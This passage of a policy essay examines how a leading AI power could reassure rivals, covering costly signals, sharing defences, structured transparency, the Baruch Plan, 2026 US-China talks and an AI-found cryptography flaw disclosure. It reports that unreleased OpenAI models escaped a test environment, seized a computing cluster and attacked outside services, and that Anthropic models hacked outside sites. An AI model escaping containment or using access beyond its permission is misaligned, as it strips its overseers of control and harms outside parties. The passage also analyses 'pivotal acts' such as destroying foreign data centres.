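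This protects China only if the partners have a veto. Washington's allies had no say when it cut off Mythos. If other countries supply minerals, money and sites while one government controls the models, the coalition strengthens that government without restraining it much. China would have more reason to feel reassured if the defenses could not work without the consent of India, Singapore or the Emirates, since it has influence over all three.

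China can also try to keep the coalition loose. Schweller describes how Napoleon and Hitler kept potential enemies apart by offering some of them a share of the gains. China does not have to offer territory, because cheap open-weight models and trade may be enough to persuade a middle power to keep an alternative to the coalition. Beijing would find a coalition full of hedging members less frightening than one whose members had nowhere else to go.

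## How a defensive buildup could be made believable

A leader that wants only to defend itself cannot convince its rival just by saying so, because a leader that planned to seize control would say the same thing. It needs *reassurance*, meaning measures that persuade the rival that the leader does not intend to attack or dominate it.

### Costly signals

In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that a state can reveal peaceful motives through military policies such as accepting arms control, choosing defensive weapons over offensive ones, or cutting its forces unilaterally. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), argued that such gestures work only if they are *costly signals*, actions that a peaceful state would be willing to take but a hostile state would not, because it would lose too much by taking them.

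Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader could scrap a force of long-range attack drones. A peaceful leader would lose 5 by doing so, since it would rarely need them, while a leader planning conquest would lose 40. If the rival responds by calling off its sabotage, either kind of leader gains 20. The peaceful leader therefore scraps the drones and comes out 15 ahead, while the hostile one keeps them because scrapping them would leave it 20 behind. A speech would not help the rival tell them apart, since either kind of leader could give one without losing anything.

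Scrapping the drones stops working as a signal if the rival's trust is worth much more to a hostile leader. A leader that needs only six months without interference to finish a superintelligence might value that trust at 60 and would scrap the drones to get it. Costly signals are therefore most informative early, while ordinary weapons still matter to the leader's plans.

A signal can be useful even if some hostile leaders would fake it. In the earlier worked example, a rival whose attack was sure to work would attack if it thought a bid for control was more than 17 percent likely. Suppose the rival's estimate starts at 33 percent, and that every peaceful leader would make a particular concession but only 40 percent of hostile ones would. After seeing the concession, the rival should lower its estimate to about 17 percent. If 60 percent of hostile leaders would make it, the estimate falls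 only to 23 percent, and the rival would still attack. A second concession, just as hard to fake, would lower the estimate to 15 percent.

Kydd applied the idea to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. The Soviet Union could defend itself without these forces but would have needed them to invade West Germany. Changing Western opinion still took a series of concessions over several years.

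### What the leader could offer

Delaney doubts that anything the leader said or did beforehand would bind it once it had a decisive strategic advantage and other countries could no longer put effective pressure on it. It is hard for any such measure to resolve this doubt, but one that doesn't may still help until the leader reaches that position.

The leader could most easily offer the rival the defenses themselves, such as software repairs, security proofs or vaccine designs. The rival could test these tools on its own computers, and the leader could not take them back however far ahead it got. But the tools would become outdated, and the leader could stop sending new ones. By sharing them, the leader would also lose some of its technical edge and might reveal how its AI works.

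Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. This arrangement suits a leader that wants influence, but a rival that fears being cut off would rather receive everything at the start. Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan's promise to share missile defenses later, so a leader would do better to deliver some tools before asking for anything.

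Countries may give up less by sharing AI safety research than by sharing anything else. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends that both countries publish their latest work on alignment and control. It argues that such work gives no lasting competitive advantage, because keeping a safety technique secret makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable model. The United States might therefore benefit from publishing even if China did not.

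Leaving the rival's nuclear deterrent intact would reassure the rival more, but it would also require more of the leader. The leader would have to limit its missile shields, stop trying to track the rival's submarines, and accept that its own cities remained vulnerable. In the earlier illustration, a surprise attack left the rival with 100 warheads, and the shield could stop them all. If the leader built only enough interceptors to stop 20, the other 80 would get through.

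The rival could count interceptors and radars, but it could not tell whether the leader's AI had learned to find submarines. If Fearon is right that advanced AI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, this measure passes Delaney's test, because the rival would rely on its own weapons rather than on a promise. But if superintelligence could disarm such a power, the measure would fail when the rival needed it.

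The leader could also leave its AI projects open to sabotage. Delaney lists steps for people who favor this, such as building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Mueller thinks it would be hard to make the American AI industry vulnerable enough, since it is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned. The option of sabotage would also stop protecting the rival once the leader had finished its superintelligence.

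The leader could also give up plainly offensive weapons, as Gorbachev did with his river-crossing units. It would lose options it might want in some other war, and the rival could use satellites to watch the equipment leave. How long the concession lasts depends on how fast the leader could rebuild. If its factories need three years to replace the weapons, the rival may get three years' warning, but if superintelligent AI could replace them in three months, the rival would get only three months. The leader also could not convincingly give up some offensive tools. If it deleted its collection of secret software flaws, for example, it could not prove that it had kept no copy.

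Delaney raises an idea for the period after the leader has won. AI companies write *model specifications*, documents that set out how their systems should behave. The United States could use one to require that its AI not help overthrow foreign governments and that it block any attempt to create an AI without this safeguard. The United States would be giving up some of the power it had worked for, and Delaney thinks it might refuse to accept such a strict limit.

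A rival could read the specification but would struggle to confirm that the AI followed it or that the leader had no other AI with different rules. If the safeguard did work, it would last, because the AI would enforce it even against its own makers. But they might hesitate to adopt it, because they could not easily correct a mistake in the rule.

Joint control would give the rival better information than any inspection, because the rival could put its own staff inside the project. If the system would run only with both sides' approval, the rival would also not have to rely on the leader's promises. *towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, argues for centralized, transparent AI development under oversight, because states without adequate assurances will see any front-runner as a threat. The leader would lose speed, secrecy and the freedom to decide alone. But it might build a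 second system in secret, or seize the shared one if it stood on the leader's territory. Mueller mentions a weaker version, a multinational project that excludes China but still reassures it because America's partners would have a moderating influence.

Finally, the leader could slow down, though it would lose some of its lead and delay whatever good the technology might do. A rival would need ways to check the slowdown, and IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to develop them, starting with hardware test sites and one fully verifiable data center. Slowing down fails Delaney's test too, but it delays the point at which nothing constrains the leader, and the two sides could use the time to arrange longer-lasting measures. It is also good evidence of the leader's intentions, since a leader bent on dominance would hate to give up its lead. Mueller cautions that foreign governments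 tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions, so restraint may not change their minds much.

The country leading in AI might decide that domination wasn't worth the trouble, even if no promise could bind it. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which the leader would almost certainly win, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would also suffer almost no harm. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might prefer trade and rapid growth to a confrontation with China, particularly if some Chinese missiles still worked. Measures that keep betrayal damaging for the leader could therefore be useful even after promises stop binding it.

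### Combining protection and restraint

Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance and rewards that make peace more attractive. He expects governments to mix all three, but points out that they conflict. A state cannot fully protect its data centers and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce the rival's suspicion but make it better at attacking, and the weapons needed for retaliation may frighten the rival.

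Some measures, such as better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack, avoid these conflicts. Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate how much AGI could add to its military power, though he thinks Washington has less influence over this than the companies that make large claims to attract investors. A leading state that announced a pivotal act would be ignoring this advice.

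Mazarr relies more on restraint. In the strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and the United States would show restraint in how it used its new abilities. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, so he adds close monitoring of foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind and, most importantly, resilience, from dispersed data centers to disaster recovery. Each side would keep the ability to retaliate, as in the Cold War, so neither could expect to get away with a first strike.

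A defensive buildup would fit this strategy quite well, as long as superintelligence arrives gradually and at different times in different fields, as Mazarr expects. If one side suddenly pulled far ahead, the other would have to rely on the part of the strategy he considers weakest.

The AGI Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller also draws on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter any weapons its adversaries gained from AI, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed. It would not try to win the race or restrict its pace. A state that believed it could survive coming second would have less need for a pivotal act, and its rivals might find that reassuring. But they would see only the preparations, and could have trouble telling weapons designed to counter their forces from weapons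 designed to attack them.

Drexler goes further and says that both sides should prefer defense out of self-interest. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no state can justifiably be confident of winning. New algorithms keep upsetting predictions based on chips, and weapons that succeed in tests often fail in war. Governments also don't know what their rivals have already stolen or broken into. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, was inside critical American infrastructure for years before investigators discovered it in 2023.

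The essay *Coercive Cooperation* gives illustrative payoffs for two rival states. If both seek defensive stability, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each gambles on either getting 100 or losing 100. With these payoffs, a state should prefer mutual defense to the gamble unless it is more than 97.5 percent sure of winning.

Drexler thinks that well-informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. By his numbers, though, a state whose rival is cooperating could gain another 5 by seeking domination. Weak monitoring might be enough to remove this temptation. If discovery led to an even race, worth 0 on average, a 5 percent chance of discovery would cancel the gain. Drexler concedes that his figures may undervalue the "joys of crushing an adversary". If domination were worth 150, the chance of discovery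 would have to be 44 percent.

The argument is least persuasive to a leader that is sure of success, and a leader probably wouldn't announce a pivotal act unless it was at least fairly sure. Drexler warns that a state convinced it was losing might consider extreme responses, including nuclear ones. He also expects secure software to come first, then better verification tools, then enormous manufacturing capacity, and finally verifiable defenses on an overwhelming scale. A rival would therefore see the leader's new factories go up before it could tell what they would mostly make.

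Drexler recommends that if one side hesitates, the other should press it towards an arrangement that benefits both, preferably by warning of the dangers of racing rather than by making threats. He adds that a state that understands mutual security is feasible and still rejects it may be revealing hostile intent. Leaders should be slow to draw that conclusion, because a state may also refuse out of fear. Gorbachev rejected Reagan's terms largely because he feared what the United States could do during the transition.

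### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also hacked outside sites. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

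The same month, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that over 1,300 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development done by AI itself. The letter did not specify what pacing would involve. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

IFP assessed the letter in August and found evidence that companies were progressing rapidly towards automating AI research, but thought the dangers and the value of pacing were harder to measure. It proposed that the government identify which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. Developers that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing AI, though progress might still be much faster than it is today.

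IFP also wants Washington to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits. But officials in Beijing would read that alongside the same report's recommendation to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines to extend the American lead.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let leading companies use regulation for their own benefit.

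In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause for another reason: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei has answered this objection by proposing to combine pacing with continued limits on chip sales to China, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. This might reduce the risk of an accident, but it is weak as a costly signal to Beijing, because a leading country that wanted to dominate China could accept the same terms.

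Official talks moved slowly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks during Trump's visit to China in May. In late August, a post from China's state broadcaster set out two principles for them. Negotiators should distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules applied equally to its own companies. The Center for American Progress thought Washington had mostly met the second demand, since it had restricted the release of American models but not Chinese ones. It suggested five results for the talks:

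| Suggested result | What the two governments did |
|---|---|
| An emergency line for AI safety concerns | Agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat | Had not settled in September who would decide what counts |
| A working group on pacing | Planned a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in general |
| Open publication of alignment and control research | Expected to exchange methods for testing models, according to Bessent |
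| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | Issued separate statements after the September summit |

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that a US-China summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

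The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot in the spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report wrongly described the ship as carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst found the error. CNN published the story two days before negotiators met in New York, but neither government has said that it led to the channel.

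In a November 10 speech, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said the competition would not affect the agreement. But Mueller expects foreign governments to give more weight to actions, such as the new chip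 rules, than to words when the two don't match.

The agreement on human involvement also requires little sacrifice from either government, and neither could easily check whether the other was complying. It would still allow a pivotal act, such as using an AI to destroy every foreign data center, if a president personally ordered it.

Even the offer to talk did not reassure everyone. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. They expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway, which it did in November.

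### Could reassurance make a pivotal act acceptable?

A leader that has announced a pivotal act has told its rival what will happen to the rival's AI program, so the leader can at most hope to prove that it will do nothing worse.

That might be enough in some circumstances. In the earlier example, the rival expected to have 0.05 left after a pivotal act and 0.3 after a war. If lasting guarantees raised the 0.05 above 0.3, the rival would do better to let the act happen. The guarantees would have to protect its government and territory and give it a share of the benefits, without depending on the leader's goodwill.

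The rival's nuclear deterrent is the most plausible guarantee, but the leader's method could make it worthless. Machines that could find and destroy every AI chip on Earth could probably destroy the electronics in missiles too. A promise to spare the missiles would be more believable if the leader could disable only a dozen training sites. Delaney's safeguard would not protect the rival's AI program, because an AI could destroy every data center in China and still leave the government in office. Mazarr's promise not to attack AI programs would protect it, but the leader would have to abandon the pivotal act.

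Joint control comes closest to making such an act acceptable. If the rival could veto the act, the leader would probably have to shut down its own competing projects on the same terms. The two would then be enforcing an agreement, much as in Critch's pivotal process.

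## How much of either plan could be carried out in the open

Joint control would let the rival see nearly everything the leader was doing. A leader that kept control for itself would have to decide how much to reveal. It might publish its aims but hide what its AI systems can do, demonstrate a capability without explaining the methods behind it, or disclose its aims, capabilities and methods but not its timing.

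### What each plan could reveal

A pivotal act could still succeed after the leader published its aim, although publishing it would warn everyone with a reason to stop the act. Revealing capabilities is riskier. If the leader demonstrated machines small enough to drift through the air, its rivals could guess how it planned to reach their chips and start fitting air filters. If it revealed the method, they wouldn't have to guess. The leader must also keep the date secret, because a rival could use it to attack a week earlier or hide its chips in time.

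A leader might reveal its whole plan if it were certain that its rivals could not stop it even with warning. It could then present the plan as an ultimatum and hope that they would switch off their own data centers. But nobody could rehearse a pivotal act against a real opponent, so a leader would need extraordinary confidence to give up surprise.

If the leader publishes only the aim, the rival learns the most frightening part of the plan and none of the details that might limit its fear. But to prove, for example, that its attack could reach only a few large training sites, the leader would have to show how the attack worked, and the rival could then block it.

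A leader can be much more open about defensive services. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Software with a published security proof comes close to this standard, and outsiders who study it may find mistakes that its makers missed.

Other defenses work partly because attackers do not know where the gaps are. Suppose there are 100 ways to attack a country with engineered germs and the defenders have prepared for 90. An attacker who chooses blindly has a 10 percent chance of picking one that works. If the defenders publish their list, the attacker can pick one that works every time. Even a software fix can help attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one, find the flaw and use it against anyone who has not installed the fix.

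The leader could publish a timetable for protecting hospitals and power grids without much risk. But a timetable for protecting its own AI projects would tell the rival how much longer it could sabotage them, so the leader would want to keep that timetable secret.

### Why thorough inspection can be dangerous

A rival would want to check what the leader published, but Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse AI inspections that would expose unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find the same obstacle in arms control generally. Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing on limits. Fear of cheating only partly explains why they don't, because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

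Monitoring under an agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather break the agreement and use the military advantage it has gained.

Invented numbers illustrate the first condition in their model. A state can spend 1 on a secret weapons program that has a 10 percent chance of success in the next few months. Success would leave it 50 better off than being caught and punished, so the program is worth 5 − 1, or 4. The state receives a reward worth 10 for complying, which it loses if the other side catches it cheating or the weapon appears. It will comply only if cheating carries at least a 40 percent chance of losing the reward. The weapon's appearance accounts for 10 of those percentage points. To account for the other 30, monitoring must catch at least a third of the programs that have not yet succeeded.

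Suppose spies and satellites would catch 20 percent of a state's violations, and inspectors would raise this to 50 percent, enough to make the state comply when it would otherwise cheat. But if the inspectors also learn where its command posts and missile stores are, the other side may gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. In that case the state won't let them in, and there may be no level of inspection that reveals enough to deter cheating but too little to make an attack worthwhile.

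Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most American-Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

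The theory fits these cases well, although a government that is cheating also has reason to complain about spies. The problem it describes is especially serious for a defensive buildup in AI, because an inspector who examined the leader's defenses closely enough to confirm they were genuine would also find the gaps in them.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it openly proposed a plan to stabilize the world. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on June 14. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and license and inspect the rest. It would punish countries that broke the rules, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect an offender.

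The order of the steps mattered as much as the terms. The authority would first survey the world's uranium, then take control of mines and plants in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system was working, and Baruch gave no dates for any of the steps.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Soviet officials also objected to losing their veto, to an authority in which America's friends would have a majority, and to inspections that they considered interference in their internal affairs.

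Both governments reasonably feared going first. The uranium survey would have sent foreigners across Soviet territory while the United States still had its bombs, and their findings could have helped American bomber crews locate mines and factories. Under Gromyko's proposed sequence, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

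The Soviet Union was building its own bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied details of the American design. Soviet scientists started their first reactor on December 25, 1946. A few days later, the UN commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

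Stalin therefore had two reasons to keep inspectors out, since they could have found targets and would have found the program. His refusal alone does not show which mattered more. He might well have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb, even if it had strictly limited inspections.

American openness had limits too. The government had published a general account of how it made the bomb, and it invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones, to watch two test explosions at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. But it kept secret the size of its arsenal, which was only about nine bombs that summer. Disclosing the number might have calmed Moscow slightly, but it would also have shown how little the United States could do in a war.

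A leader in AI that promised to share control at the end of a long process would be following the same order of steps as the Baruch Plan. The rival would have to open its laboratories first, while the leader kept its most powerful systems until last. The rival could keep negotiating politely for as long as its own program needed, as the Soviet Union did.

### Revealing agreed facts and nothing more

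The Baruch Plan relied on human inspectors, who would also remember things they saw but had not come to check. Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposes replacing much of this inspection with *structured transparency*, tools that control who gets which information. Redaction removes secret details from a record. Query filters allow only certain questions, and rate limits restrict how often anyone can ask them. AI can also search private data for signs of a specific threat, such as a biological weapon, without showing the data to a person. Drexler thinks states could use these tools to give each other limited assurances about their forces and so ease the security dilemma.

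Suppose the leader has promised not to train any AI model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Its chips send their records to a sealed computer that both sides helped to build. Once a month, the rival may ask the computer only whether any training run exceeded the limit, and it answers yes or no. The leader's model designs, training data and chip locations never leave the machine. If the answer is yes, the agreement allows a fuller inspection.

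The restriction to one fixed question is essential, because a rival that could choose its questions could learn a great deal from yes-or-no answers. Twenty answers are enough to identify a single square on a map of a million. A rival could ask whether a missile submarine was in the northern half of the ocean, then whether it was in the eastern half of that area, and so on, until it could find the submarine almost as well as if it had the leader's charts. Twelve answers a year to a fixed question about the training limit would tell it very little about anything else.

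If this worked, it would remove much of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. In the earlier example, it could raise the chance of catching a cheat from 20 to 50 percent without helping anyone plan an attack. The forum post *defense favoured coordination design sketches* describes a similar role for AI in the near future, in which secure systems act as trusted intermediaries for information that is now too sensitive to bring to a negotiation.

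Drexler acknowledges that computational complexity, reliability and trust are still problems. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the sealed computer. The computer could examine only the records it received, so it might correctly report no violation while undeclared chips were running elsewhere. The rival's most important question is whether the leader's defenses are really a bid for control, and training records can't show that. Engineers can filter questions about facts, but both governments would first have to agree on which facts would settle this question.

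After an alarm, the rival might be able to convince other governments only by revealing evidence the sealed computer was designed to protect. Coe and Vaynman describe a related "disclosure dilemma", in which publicizing proof that one state has cheated can weaken other states' reasons to comply or make later cheating harder to catch.

### Whether a fast, visible race would be safer

Secrecy can be dangerous even when nobody is cheating. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the greatest danger lies in a "pre-AGI zone", when states cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what would provoke them. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the period, and a more visible race would let governments correct their guesses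 about each other during it.

Kreps assumes that states could observe one another's test results, the size of their training runs and some facts about their models, while the designs and data stayed private. She also expects AGI to help by forecasting how an adversary would react to sanctions or a blockade. Rivals whose forecasts roughly agreed would be less likely to misread each other. She concedes that a state that opens up alone may lose an advantage to one that doesn't, and that shared systems could spread the same mistakes, so she recommends small steps that others can verify.

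Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the speed is the problem. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold a model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Brundage attributes some of this change to better procedures and the rest to competition. He also thinks the leading companies are far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so haste in one country could give another country dangerous AI.

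Brundage and Kreps disagree more about pace than about visibility. Brundage wants safety and security standards that governments can verify worldwide, which would require at least as much openness as Kreps describes. A slow race with published test results would also reduce the ambiguity Kreps fears, so visibility does not require speed. The collection's editors raise a more serious problem for Kreps, which is that competition itself may make companies and states less willing to be open.

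Her Cold War comparison is also only partly helpful. The Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis came after the Soviet test of 1949, when each side knew that the other had the bomb, although neither was sure how many bombs the other had or what it intended. In some formal models, rivals race harder if they learn that they are close to each other.

Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, in which case governments might spend decades in the dangerous period of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would do nearly every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote has been much closer to his forecast than to hers. If he is right, the period will be short, and rushing through it would gain little. If the leader has also announced a pivotal act, the rival will most fear the moment the ambiguity ends.

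### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about a dangerous AI capability. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

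| | Made public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | To speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers | Nothing known |
| Capabilities | Unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Which algorithms, and how badly the weaknesses affect them |
| Methods | None | How the researchers found the weaknesses |
| Timing | Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 | The exact dates of the discoveries |

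The companies could say this much because a remedy already existed. The new standards use different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses, so people could protect themselves without learning what was wrong with the old systems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described in detail attacks found by Claude that did not affect any system in use. Developers of defensive AI could follow the same rule, but they would then disclose the least about the most important weaknesses.

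Similarly, in September OpenAI had publicly rated its Astra model's cyber abilities as "critical" but at first limited the strongest of them to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the cryptographic discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Its chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He saw no immediate threat, and the agency kept its timetable, under which the most important systems change over by the end of 2030.

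Partial secrecy proved hard to manage. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move immediately, citing a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, since a weakness that only a powerful state can exploit may endanger military secrets long before it endangers bank accounts. But the public could not check this, because the agencies had withheld the details that would have reconciled the two statements.

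Others filled the gap. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of cryptography. Elon Musk wrote that older protocols were no longer secure. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, considers this a misreading of the warnings.

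Bitcoin's owners use elliptic-curve cryptography to prove their right to spend it, and its price fell almost 14 percent on December 3, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). The joint statement two days later was partly meant to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes it as part of a coordinated effort with the White House after a week of seemingly mixed messages. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had still not said whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin.

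Withholding the methods may give defenders only limited time, because other researchers now know there is something to find, and some of them have capable AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report that Chinese models helped find 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese standards, 25 of them critical. The report came out on November 30, before the American warning, so it was not a response. It also concerned experimental systems, and finding flaws in them may be much easier than breaking cryptography that experts have studied for decades.

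Beijing could use the American warning to protect its own networks, as intended under a defensive plan. But the NSA collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so Beijing would also have to consider what the agency could have done with the discovery before December. The companies gave no dates more exact than "recent months". Withholding the exact dates may make it harder for others to reconstruct the work, but it also prevents a rival from judging how long its messages may have been exposed.
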